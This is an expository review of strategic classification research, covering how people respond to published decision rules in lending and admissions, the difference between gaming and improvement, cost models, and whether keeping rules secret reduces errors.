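# Published decision rules that encourage people to improve: models, trade-offs and main results of strategic classification

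## What happens when people know the rule that will judge them?

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and can act on that knowledge. Banks, universities and employers judge people by a handful of measured facts, usually chosen because they were linked with success in past cases. Once applicants know which facts count, some change those facts before they apply. Researchers in the field, which lies between computer science and economics, work out how people will respond to a given rule, how that response alters the decision-maker's results, and which rule to publish given both. The name is not quite settled. Podimata (2025) prefers "incentive-aware" to "strategic" in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*.

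A bank that publishes its lending rule records facts about each applicant, such as salary, education and credit history. These are the applicant's features, written x. The outcome the bank cares about is the applicant's qualification, written y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. The bank cannot see y when it decides, and it never learns y for the applicants it rejects, because they have no loan to repay. It instead uses data on past borrowers to estimate P(y=1|x), the probability of repayment given the features. Its decision policy, written π, gives the probability π(x) that an applicant with features x gets the loan. A simple cut-off sets π(x) to 1 above some score and to 0 below it, but values in between are also allowed. *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues, 2019) sets up the lending problem in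 these terms.

Decision makers are often not free to choose whether to publish their rules. Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, quote Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, as saying that lenders must be able to trace and explain the effect of every variable on the score in markets where regulators scrutinise scoring. A borrower who understands that explanation also knows what to work on.

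### The order of play

The standard model is a game with a fixed sequence.

1. Applicants arrive with features that the bank has not yet seen.
2. The bank commits to a policy and publishes it.
3. Applicants read the policy and compare it with their own features.
4. Each applicant decides whether to change any features, and pays for the change in money or effort.
5. The bank sees the new features and applies the policy it published.

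Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds knowing the commitment. Once the bank commits, it cannot tighten the rule after seeing applicants' features. But committing lets it predict how applicants would respond to each policy it might publish, and choose a policy accordingly. It generally cannot infer an applicant's original features from the ones it sees at step 5. Step 3 is an idealisation because, as Podimata remarks, people adapt to rules but seldom have full information about them.

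At step 4 the model needs an account of what people do, and nearly all of the literature uses the same one. An applicant with features x moves to whichever features x′ give the largest value of

π(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c, the cost function, gives the price of getting from x to x′. This move is the applicant's best response. The first term is the benefit (the chance of a loan, with the loan itself counted as worth 1) and the second is what the applicant pays to get that chance.

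Suppose the bank approves everyone who owes less than a fifth of a year's income. One applicant owes a quarter, and getting under the limit would cost her 0.4 on the scale where the loan is worth 1, so she does it and gains 0.6. Another owes a full year's income. Getting under the limit would cost him 1.3, so he doesn't try, and the bank refuses him. Neither has any reason to repay more than the rule requires, because extra repayment adds to the cost without improving the chance of approval.

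Together, these choices change the distribution of applicants' features, leaving fewer applicants just above the debt limit and more just below it. Tsirtsis and colleagues write the distribution induced by a policy π as P(x|π), where x is an applicant's features. Because each policy the bank might publish induces a different distribution, last year's applicant data, used without adjustment, are a poor guide to how a new policy will perform.

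### Gaming and improvement

Whether the bank should welcome the response depends on how people met the threshold. Suppose the bank finds that customers with several credit accounts repay more often, so its rule gives points for accounts. An applicant who opens two more cards a month before applying gains points but is no more likely to repay. This is gaming, because she gets a better decision without becoming better qualified. An applicant who pays off an old debt also gains points, but this is improvement, because she now has fewer claims on her salary and is more likely to repay.

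Tsirtsis and colleagues give examples of the second kind from outside banking. An insurer that bases its prices on speeding tickets may get more careful drivers. A law firm that considers internships when hiring may get applicants who have done more internships and work better as a result. In each case the decision-maker benefits from telling people what it looks at.

It is not always obvious whether a change is gaming or improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, though one would expect it to. They define the distinction precisely by whether the change of features causes a change in y. They also point out that the words "gaming" and "improvement" carry a moral judgement, usually that of whoever runs the system, and they cite an argument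 by Burrell and colleagues that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to get some control over a rule that governs them.

Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, cite an example from the writer Virginia Eubanks. If a child-welfare agency's risk score counts a family's past use of food stamps or public housing, families may avoid that help for fear of raising their score. These families aren't cheating, and going without help may leave them worse off.

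### Goodhart's law and hidden effort

Economists recognized the problem with the extra credit cards long before computer scientists studied it. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gamba and Hennessy quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, as worrying that people now work so hard on their credit scores that the scores may no longer mean what they used to.

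Goodhart has since applied his own law to published prediction models. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who estimates a formula from clean past data and posts it for future applicants, who can then inflate their inputs at a cost. Suppose a single input has weight β in the formula, and inflating it by an amount a has a cost of (c/2)a². Each person inflates the input until going further would cost more than it adds to the predicted score, which happens at a = β/c. This raises the predicted score by β²/c, at a cost to the person of β²/(2c).

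With β = 2 and c = 1, everyone raises their score by 4 points at a cost of 2 points. The statistician can predict this and subtracts 4 points from everyone's score, so applicants end up with the scores they started with and still bear the cost. They have to keep changing their inputs, because an applicant who didn't would score 4 points below the truth. The predictions are as accurate as if nobody had changed the data, and the applicants bear the whole cost.

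The lender can correct for inflated figures here because everyone inflates by the same amount, so "collapse" is too strong a word for this case. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, the cost of manipulation varies between borrowers and the lender cannot see it, so a high reported figure may come from a sound borrower or from one with a low cost of manipulation. If the lender estimates a formula on unmanipulated data and then re-estimates it on borrowers who have responded to it, the intercept, the slope or both fall, unless the feature never predicted repayment.

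Alongside Goodhart's law, which concerns the measure, economists studied a related problem with the work behind it. This problem arises whenever an employer cannot observe effort and has to reward something visible instead. Steven Kerr's 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, gives many examples. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when a job has several parts, a reward for the part the employer can measure draws attention away from the parts it cannot, and that a flat wage with no bonus may be the best contract. Its leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and writing. A bank is in much the same position because it would like to reward prudence but can see only balances.

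### From resisting adaptation to drawing on it

Computer scientists came to the subject through spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a filter and a spammer who disguises messages, for instance by adding innocent-looking words, whenever getting through is worth the effort. Senders of honest mail do not adapt. The filter's designer works out which disguise takes the spammer the least effort and adjusts the filter to catch it. In the paper's tests, such a filter could do far better than an ordinary one.

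In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) used the order of moves given above, in which the designer commits first and the spammer responds, because a spammer can probe a filter until he knows how it behaves. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) named the field in *Strategic Classification* and extended the game to people such as school applicants. They still judged a rule by how well it matched each person's original features.

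Treating every adaptation as an attack is about right for spam, because a reworded spam message is still spam, but it is a strong assumption for loan applicants. If every change is an attack, the ideal rule gives a decision that nothing an applicant does can change, and such a rule gives nobody a reason to pay off a debt. Kleinberg and Raghavan made this objection in a paper that first circulated in 2018, and most later accounts date the field's change of direction to that paper.

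In their example, a teacher announces how much the test and the homework will count towards the final grade. A student can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. The teacher sees the two marks but not the effort behind them, so she cannot reward studying directly. Instead, she has to find weights that make studying the student's best use of time. This turns the economists' problem of hidden effort into a question about how to design a scoring formula.

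Around 2018, researchers began to build the idea that some responses are welcome into the game, and to look for the decision rules that follow. Miller and colleagues find an earlier version of the idea in 1997 work on lending statistics, and another version in a 2018 article by the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky.

Hardt and colleagues assume that a person's qualification stays fixed when their features change, while Tsirtsis and colleagues hold P(y=1|x) fixed, so an applicant who reaches a better set of features becomes as good a risk as someone who had those features all along. Because of this difference, the same move from x to x′ is pure gaming in the first model and pure improvement in the second. Neither assumption is an empirical finding about borrowers. A real lending rule will include some features that applicants can change without becoming a better risk and others that make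 them a better risk when they change, and the bank may not know which are which.

*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) studies how well a decision-maker can learn a rule from examples when the people being judged actually improve. Earlier work had studied this question mostly for manipulation. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) still sorts the literature into models where people can only game the rule and models where they can both game it and improve.

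### Three aims for one rule

When people can improve, "the best rule" can mean more than one thing. Much of the earlier work sought the most accurate rule, the one that makes the fewest mistakes in accepting qualified people and rejecting others after everyone has responded to it.

A bank may care more about profit than accuracy. Tsirtsis and colleagues define profit as the average of π(x) × (P(y=1|x) − γ) over the features people have after responding to the rule, where γ, between 0 and 1, is the cost of making a loan in units of repaid loans. At γ = 0.6, a loan to someone who repays with probability 0.7 earns 0.1 on average, and a loan to someone who repays with probability 0.55 loses 0.05. A rule built for profit would therefore reject the second applicant, even though a rule built for accuracy would accept her because she is more likely to repay than not.

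The third aim is people's improvement, measured as their average qualification after they respond to the rule minus the average before. This counts everyone who became a better risk, including those the bank then refuses. Improvement conflicts with accuracy most clearly when the best predictors are things nobody can change, because a rule based on them may predict very well but encourage no improvement. Podimata describes work by Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod that treats better outcomes and better predictions as separate objectives, with a separate algorithm for each.

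The most profitable rule may not be the one that produces the most improvement, even when every change is honest. Suppose γ is still 0.6 and there are 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7. Each can raise that probability by at most 0.2 by paying off a debt, at a cost below the value of the loan. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 0.9, the stronger 40 pay off their debts and get loans, while the other 60 cannot reach the cut-off and have no reason to try. The expected number of people who would repay a loan rises by 8, and the bank earns 40 × 0.3 = 12. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 0.5, the stronger 40 already qualify, the weaker 60 pay off their debts instead, and the expected number rises by 12. But the bank now loses 0.1 on each of those 60 loans and earns only 0.1 on each of the other 40, for a total loss of 2. A bank free to choose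 between the two cut-offs will therefore publish 0.9, although 0.5 would produce more improvement.

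## What do the models assume about people and costs?

The bank that compared cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.5 could predict what every applicant would do. Each applicant knew the rule, acted once and chose the action that left them best off. The bank knew what that action would cost them, and it knew that paying off a debt would make them more likely to repay a loan. A model needs assumptions like these to make predictions, and most papers on strategic classification make nearly the same ones. Several of these assumptions are doubtful, and changing them can change which rule is best.

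### Does a higher score mean a better candidate?

Consider a school that admits applicants by a test score from 0 to 100, with ten applicants at each whole number. Those who start at 60 or more are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant and every extra point costs 0.05, so applicants will add up to 20 points to get in. (Someone exactly 20 points short gains nothing by it; assume they do it anyway.)

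If the extra points come from gaming, a cut-off of 60 admits everyone from 40 up, including 200 people who are not qualified. The school can restore accuracy by publishing a cut-off of 80, because only people who started at 60 or above can reach it without the cost exceeding the value of admission. But qualified people who started below 80 must now raise their scores to get in. The cost is 0.05 for an applicant who started at 79 and 1, the full value of admission, for one who started at 60. Researchers call this cost to qualified people the social burden of a rule.

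If the extra points are real improvement, the cut-off of 60 does more good. Applicants from 40 to 59 work their way up to 60, which raises the number of qualified applicants from 410 to 610. A cut-off of 80 brings nobody below 60 up to standard. It only makes already qualified applicants, those who started between 60 and 79, work harder. The school can't choose between the cut-offs on accuracy, because under real improvement both admit every qualified applicant and nobody else.

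The two cases differ in how they affect P(y=1|x), the probability that someone with features x is qualified. Before the school publishes anything, an applicant with a score of 60 is certain to be qualified. Once it publishes a cut-off of 60, 210 applicants have that score. Under gaming, only ten of them are qualified, so the probability drops from 1 to 1/21. Under real improvement, all 210 are qualified and it stays at 1. Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the probability stays the same, which lets a bank apply what it learned from past borrowers to people who have since responded to its rule. They say they assume this for simplicity, and they accept that the probabilities may shift if the features do not cause repayment. They leave policies that allow for such shifts to future research.

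Some newer models let people either improve or manipulate. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), each person can improve, manipulate or do nothing, and who does which depends on the cost of improving. When this cost is low, people some way below the cut-off improve and people close to it manipulate. When it is moderate, it is too high for those furthest below the cut-off. When it is very high, nobody improves, and people either manipulate or do nothing.

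### Putting a price on every change

In the school example, a single number, 0.05, gives the cost of every move. If a lender records ten features with ten possible values each, there are ten billion combinations. Specifying a separate cost for every move between them would be impractical, so papers assume a formula for the cost.

A common choice is a cost that depends on distance, c(x, x′) = φ(‖x′ − x‖), where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the old features x and the new features x′, and φ is any function that never falls as the distance grows. Podimata lists two usual ways of measuring distance. If one score rises by 3 points and another by 4, the distance is 7 when the changes are added up and 5 when it is measured in a straight line. Distance-based costs simplify the geometry because each person can reach everything within a fixed radius. But they assign the same cost to losing ten points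 as to gaining ten, even though losing points on an exam is usually easier.

The models also usually assume that a given change costs the same for everyone. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under this assumption, the number of examples needed to learn a good linear rule (one that adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off) grows with the number of features, much as it does when nobody responds to the rule. If the cost can vary from person to person without restriction, no number of examples is enough in the worst case, even with only two features.

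Separable costs put a price on each set of features instead of on each move:

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same price list, and changing features costs the difference between the new and old prices, or nothing if the new features are cheaper. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents would soon buy books that go unread. Going from 50 books to 100 would cost them the price of 50 books.

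Outcome-monotonic costs depend on how a change affects a person's qualification, P(y=1|x). Under the definition that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, a change costs more the further it raises P(y=1|x), and costs nothing if it lowers it. This guarantees that at least one of the most profitable policies never gives a better-qualified person a lower chance of a positive decision than a worse-qualified one. The assumption also requires a good deal of causal knowledge, because the decision-maker has to know which changes raise the qualification.

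Two further conditions concern journeys made in stages, from x to x′ and then to x″. Costs are additive if

c(x, x′) + c(x′, x″) = c(x, x″),

as they are at a flat 0.05 a point. They are subadditive if the left side can also be larger, so that stopping on the way never saves money. With an enrolment fee of 0.2 and a charge of 0.03 per point, for example, two courses of ten points cost 1.0 and one course of twenty costs 0.8. Additive costs narrow the search for the most profitable policy enough for Tsirtsis and colleagues to offer a fast method of looking for one. They say that the method can be adapted to subadditive costs, but that the result is too complex to be practical. Features that nobody can change, such as age, fit into all of this as moves with an infinite cost.

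A manipulation graph replaces the formula with points and arrows. Each point is a possible set of features, and an arrow from one point to another means that a person can make that change. For example, a graph can show that an applicant can open a credit card this month but cannot acquire a ten-year credit history. If each arrow has a cost, the cost of a series of changes is the sum along the path. Podimata reports that a decision-maker who meets people one at a time can keep the number of mistakes within a bound that grows with the number of arrows leaving each point. Someone still has to specify the graph. According to the same survey, if the decision-maker knows only a family of graphs that includes the right one, learning becomes harder by an amount roughly logarithmic in the size of the family.

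Podimata also summarises work on these graphs as showing that any family of rules learnable from ordinary data remains learnable once people respond. This does not hold for costs in general, and *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that learnability can be lost even when both the rules and the costs are very simple.

### When every change is gaming

Hardt and colleagues treat every change of features as gaming. They call the decision-maker Jury and the applicant Contestant. Jury's rule labels each set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject), and Jury succeeds when its decision matches the correct label for Contestant's original features. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to Contestant, who will therefore change features to be accepted if the change costs less than 2.

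With separable costs, Jury can use a cut-off rule to come as close as it likes to the best achievable accuracy. Anyone who has to change their features to be accepted will choose the least costly features that the rule accepts. The cost of those features is the only thing about the rule that affects who is accepted, so Jury may as well accept everyone whose features cost at least that much. Jury then only has to choose the cut-off t. It takes a sample of people whose true labels it knows and, for each candidate t, counts the errors it would make if everyone with c₁(x) above t − 2 were accepted. It then picks the t with the fewest errors. In the school example, this gives a cut-off of 80.

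The result holds for any true labelling, even one too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn from ordinary data, because people's movements blur the fine detail. By the paper's formula, about 400,000 examples are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy with 95% confidence.

Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. "Nearly" means within a margin that shrinks as the population grows. The result holds even if Jury knows everyone's correct label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. Every nonzero cost in the proof is either 1.5, just below what acceptance is worth, or 2.5, just above it. The difficulty therefore comes from the pattern of who can reach what, and a plain manipulation graph can contain the same pattern. Hardt and colleagues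 also extend their method to an intermediate case, where the cost is the minimum of k separable costs, but the running time grows exponentially with k.

The cut-off method was tested on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Of 60 features, the test used the 15 that best separated spam from the rest and assigned each a cost for the spammer. Adding words or capital letters cost only 0.1 per standard deviation. Gaining followers cost 1. Removing a web address or phone number also cost 1, because a spam message without its link has lost its purpose.

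Hardt and colleagues then compared their rule with a support vector machine, a standard method that here draws a straight boundary between the two groups and ignores gaming. To make the test harder for their rule, they had the spammers respond to different costs from those the rule assumed. Their rule was still more accurate, even with a small amount of gaming, which is good evidence that it can tolerate moderate errors in the costs. A mixture of the two methods often did better still. The test provides little evidence about how spammers behave, however, because their responses were calculated and Hardt and colleagues describe the cost figures as rather arbitrary.

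### The free move

Sundaram and colleagues object that separable costs are unrealistic. For any two sets of features x and z, they point out, either the move from x to z or the move from z to x must be free. The proof takes three lines. Staying put costs nothing, so c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x) and c₂(z) ≤ c₁(z). Adding these and regrouping gives

[c₂(z) − c₁(x)] + [c₂(x) − c₁(z)] ≤ 0.

At least one bracket must therefore be zero or negative, and each bracket sets the cost of one of the two moves.

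A free downward move does no harm when there is a single test score, because nobody wants a lower score, but it matters when there are two. In their example, a student who averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature would have to work to show 95 and 80 instead. A student with the opposite strengths would have to work just as hard to make the reverse change, but a separable cost lets one of them switch for free. Outcome-monotonic costs also allow this by definition, because moving to whichever record predicts less success is free.

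One fix is to count the cost of every increase and give no credit for decreases. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives each feature its own cost per unit of increase. Both students then bear the full cost of the 15 points they gain, however far their score in the other subject falls. Under a linear rule, people put their effort into the feature that raises their total most per unit of cost, and nobody lowers any feature. The remedy of raising the cut-off from 60 to 80 also applies here. The paper takes the best linear rule for people who do not respond and raises its cut-off by the most that anyone can add to their total at a cost they would accept.

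### When people do not respond exactly

If people best-responded exactly to a cut-off of 60, everyone who started between 40 and 59 would move to exactly 60, so scores would pile up there and the range just below would be empty. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) cites real data without this pattern. In a set of FICO credit scores from 2003, the distribution is smooth around 620, the minimum lenders then commonly required for their best loans. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews, but the ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but teachers had caused them by adjusting marks while grading, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012.

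The credit scores are weaker evidence than the exams, because lenders use different cut-offs and may look at other facts. Still, the usual changes to the model do not solve the problem. Letting costs differ between people changes who moves, but not where they move to. If people only roughly maximise their gain, they may overshoot the cut-off, but the model still has nobody falling just short of it. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants who knew the rule both overshot and fell just short.

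The assumption also affects what happens when a decision-maker keeps updating its rule. Suppose that the added points come from gaming and that each year the school adopts whichever cut-off would have made the fewest mistakes on last year's scores. At 60, nearly everyone in the pile is unqualified, so the school moves the cut-off to 61 to exclude them. The next pile forms at 61, and the school moves the cut-off again. If everyone responds, the cut-off stops rising at 70, where just over half of the pile is qualified and the school has no reason to change it.

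If one applicant in ten never responds, the school raises its cut-off to 69 and then drops it back to 60, because the only people left between 60 and 68 are qualified applicants who did not respond, and admitting them looks safe. The cycle then repeats. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a single score, a stable cut-off exists if everyone responds, but none exists if any fraction of people, however small, does not.

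A school that plans ahead can instead set its cut-off too high if it wrongly assumes exact responses. If six applicants in ten never respond, a cut-off of 80 turns away 120 qualified people, while a cut-off of 60 would admit only 80 unqualified ones, but the school will still choose 80. The paper extends this to a wide class of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth. Across that class, assuming exact responses produces the strictest cut-off and therefore the heaviest social burden.

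Their alternative, noisy response, assumes that each person sees the cut-off plus a random error and still responds optimally to the cut-off they think they see. An applicant at 45 who believes the school requires 58 raises her score to 58, at a cost of 0.65, and the school rejects her. Another at 45 who believes it requires 68 doesn't try. Under this assumption, the pile and the gap disappear, stable rules exist again even if some people never respond, and the best cut-off is lower. The error can represent confusion about the rule or poor control over one's own score, and a decision-maker could estimate its size with a survey before publishing anything.

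Random error is a modest departure from rationality, because people are still right on average. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead models systematic bias using prospect theory, a psychological account in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities. It trains decision rules against the responses this account predicts.

### When the decision-maker does not know the costs

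If the school knows that a point costs 0.05, a cut-off of 80 removes every mistake that gaming would cause. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) think that assuming the cost is known makes the problem too easy. They argue that in the well-known examples of Goodhart's law, policy-makers got into trouble because they did not know how people would respond.

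Suppose the school publishes a cutoff of 80 and a point actually costs 0.04. Applicants can add 25 points, so 50 unqualified people with starting scores of 55 to 59 get in. If a point costs 0.10, applicants can add only 10, and the school rejects 100 qualified people who started between 60 and 69. A school that assumes a low cost of 0.04 to be safe will publish a cutoff of 85, and if the true cost is 0.05, it will reject 50 qualified people. Stricter rules prevent more gaming, but they also stop qualified people from correcting the rule's mistakes about them.

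The errors can be far larger when there are several features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider linear rules and costs that depend on the distance moved, with a different cost for each direction. For any two cost functions of this kind, however similar, they construct a population in which a perfect rule exists under each, but a rule that is perfect under one can be wrong half the time under the other.

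That population is a worst case, so the theorem doesn't contradict the spam test, in which moderately wrong costs did little damage. They also study a milder case, in which qualified and unqualified people form two bell-shaped groups on either side of the boundary. If m is the distance from the centre of each group to the boundary, σ the spread of each group, and ε the mistake about how far people can shift their scores, the wrong costs add

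Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − ε)/σ) + Φ((m + ε)/σ)]

to the error rate, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At m = 3σ, a mistake of ε = σ adds only one percentage point, but a mistake of 3σ adds 25.

Small errors in estimating costs matter most for features with low costs, because the distance people can move is inversely proportional to the cost per point. If acceptance is worth 1 and each point costs 0.02, people can move 50 points, but a decision-maker who estimates the cost at 0.01 expects them to move 100. The same error of 0.01 on a cost of 0.50 barely changes the expected distance.

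Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore advise choosing a range of plausible costs and publishing the rule with the best worst-case result across that range. If the school thinks that a point costs between 0.04 and 0.10, a cut-off of 77 makes at most 80 mistakes, whereas a cut-off of 80 can make as many as 100. They also give algorithms for finding such rules when there are many features. The range has to include the true cost, but if it is too wide, the rule will guard against costs that never occur.

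Other researchers would learn about the costs by trying out rules. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) tests such methods on loan data with 11 features and applicants who respond noisily. The lender compares the results of slightly different rules and moves towards the better ones, without writing down a cost function. But each trial applies a rule to real people, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld wrote for cases such as financial regulation, where repeated trials are too expensive or impossible. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) takes a middle course, with a two-stage model in which the firm's uncertainty about costs depends on its own decisions.

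### Wanting acceptance, acting once and knowing the rule

Most models also assume that everyone wants to be accepted and values acceptance equally. Sundaram and colleagues give a counterexample from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. People who could work from home wanted to qualify for a test, while some low-paid workers without sick leave preferred not to because they feared losing income. Letting the value of acceptance vary, and even be negative, does not increase the number of examples needed to learn a linear rule, provided that a given change costs everyone the same. But finding the linear rule that best fits those examples becomes NP-hard.

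The assumption that each person acts only once has lasted longer. Even in models where the decision-maker sets a new rule every round, a new person usually arrives to face it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* has a long-lived firm and short-lived applicants, and *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) has people arriving one by one. The modeller then doesn't have to consider whether someone who fails this year will try again, or will hold back effort in the hope of an easier rule. The assumption suits a school-leaving exam better than a credit score, which people work on for decades. Podimata describes one exception, a model by Harris and colleagues in which people build up improvements over several rounds.

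Finally, nearly all of these papers assume that people know the full rule. Podimata traces this assumption to the field's origins in the Stackelberg game. Several papers have since given people only partial information, but no way of modelling this has become standard. Full knowledge makes the decision-maker's calculation possible, because the decision-maker then only has to work out how people will respond to the rule. If people see only part of the rule, or none of it, the decision-maker also has to guess what they believe it to be.

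## Does keeping the rule secret work better than publishing it?

People cannot game a rule they know nothing about. In the school example from the previous section, admission is worth 1 to each applicant, an extra point costs 0.05, and everyone who starts at 60 or more is qualified. If the extra points came from gaming and secrecy stopped everyone from responding, the school could use a cut-off of 60. It would admit all 410 qualified applicants and nobody else, and no applicant would spend anything. A published cut-off of 80 admits the same people, but those who start between 60 and 79 spend a total of 105 to get in, which equals the value of 105 places.

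If the extra points are real improvement, the same secrecy does harm because applicants don't work towards a cut-off they don't know about. The school ends up with 410 qualified applicants instead of the 610 it would have had with a published cut-off of 60.

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) calculates how much accuracy a decision-maker loses by publishing its rule. In the model, people shift their reports towards what they would like the decision-maker to believe, and the decision-maker sorts them into groups by those reports. In one example, a professor overstates a student's ability in a recommendation letter, but only moderately, to protect her credibility. The price of transparency is the decision-maker's squared error with a public rule divided by its squared error with a hidden one. If the true values and the shifts people want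 both follow a bell curve, vary equally and are unrelated, the price is about 3.1 with four groups and 8.7 with eight. Using more groups reduces the error that would remain if everyone were honest, but does little to reduce the error from misreporting.

These ratios depend on what people do when they cannot see the rule. Akyol and colleagues assume that people then report truthfully, so in their model the ratio can never fall below 1 and secrecy never does worse than publishing the rule.

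### What people learn about a hidden rule

When a rule is secret, people try to work it out. Hardt and colleagues warned in their original paper that information about a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Germany's main credit-scoring company, SCHUFA, keeps its formula secret, and volunteers have collected credit records from the public to reconstruct it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) cite this effort in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* as evidence that people still game secret rules. They do so by estimating the rule and responding to their estimate.

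Their model changes the usual order of play.

1. The bank chooses a rule f as if everyone would see it and respond to it.
2. It keeps f secret.
3. Each applicant looks at the features of m other people, and at the bank's decisions about them, and works out an estimated rule, f̂.
4. Each applicant makes the best response to f̂.
5. The bank applies f to the features it now sees.

Let h(x) be the correct decision for someone whose original features are x, and let Δ_f̂(x) be that person's features after responding to the estimate. The bank's error rate is

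err(f, f̂) = P[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))].

If the bank had published the rule, people would have responded to f itself, and the error rate would have been err(f, f). The price of opacity is the difference:

POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

A positive price means that the bank would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

### How a small mistake spreads

Suppose the school keeps its cut-off of 80 secret, extra points come from gaming, and applicants believe the cut-off is 79. The true and estimated rules give different results only for applicants who score exactly 79, and only ten do before anyone responds. Everyone who starts between 60 and 78 then raises their score to 79 and stops there, so the school rejects them along with the ten who were already at 79. These 200 people are all qualified, and they make up nearly a fifth of the 1,010 applicants. A published cut-off of 80 would have produced no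 mistakes.

Ghalme and colleagues call these 200 people the enlargement set. It contains everyone who gets a different decision because they responded to the estimate instead of the true rule. The set can be much larger than the group that the two rules would classify differently before anyone responds, because people who respond to a cut-off gather right beside it, where a small error in the estimate is most likely to change their decision.

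The direction of the mistake matters too. If applicants believe the cut-off is 81, those who start between 61 and 79 raise their scores to 81 and get in, with slightly more effort than necessary. Only the ten who start at 60 give up, because 81 is out of their reach. The school therefore loses ten qualified applicants, compared with 200 when applicants underestimate the cut-off by one point.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the bank rejects everyone in the enlargement set under the hidden rule but would have accepted all of them under a published one. Nobody is accepted under the hidden rule who would have been rejected under the published one, because anyone who reaches an accepted set of features by following a wrong estimate could have reached it by following the true rule. Secrecy can therefore improve accuracy only by keeping out unqualified people whom the published rule would have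 let in.

This leads to a simple condition. The price of opacity is positive whenever

P(x ∈ E) > 2 err(f, f),

where E is the enlargement set. The people in E whom secrecy correctly keeps out were all mistakes under the published rule, so their share of the population cannot exceed err(f, f). If E is more than twice that size, the people whom the bank now wrongly rejects must outnumber them. The condition guarantees a positive price, but the price can also be positive without it.

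A badly chosen rule can fail the condition. Suppose the school chose a cut-off of 60, which 200 unqualified people could reach by gaming if they knew it. If the school kept the cut-off secret and everyone believed it was 59, all 200 would fall short and the school would make no mistakes. The price of opacity would then be about −0.2. Ghalme and colleagues also found a clearly negative price in a simulation where two groups overlapped, and it stayed negative even when people had many examples to learn from.

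When extra points reflect real improvement, the same wrong belief is harmful. If the secret cut-off is 60 but everyone thinks it is 59, applicants who start between 39 and 58 work their way up to 59 and stop one point short of being qualified. They have spent the effort, and the school still has only 410 qualified applicants. Ghalme and colleagues don't cover this case because they treat every response as gaming.

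### Testing the price on loan data

Ghalme and colleagues first measured how much secrecy increases the error rate, which they call the "price of opacity", on simulated scores from a bell curve, with the upper half of the population qualified. When each person learned from only a few examples, the increase was about 0.5, roughly the highest possible value, since only half the population was qualified. It fell as people saw more examples but levelled off at about 0.3 once they had 100, even though their estimates matched the true rule almost everywhere by about 30 examples.

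The next test used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. The bank's rule was built with the method of Hardt and colleagues and used six features that applicants could change, such as available credit and card use. When simulated applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to people who did not change their features in response. When applicants had to estimate the rule from a few examples, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. Even with 4,096 examples each, it fell by about four points.

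When applicants had few examples to learn from, secrecy led to the rejection of roughly half of the creditworthy applicants, who would have been approved under a published rule. Secrecy therefore gives an advantage to people with many contacts. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's former social network to work out what particular borrowers could have learned from friends and friends of friends. One borrower would have been approved on her true figures, but because the lender had rejected nearly everyone she knew, she misjudged the rule, changed her figures and was rejected for it. Another could have qualified at a reasonable cost but had too few contacts to know this, and did not try.

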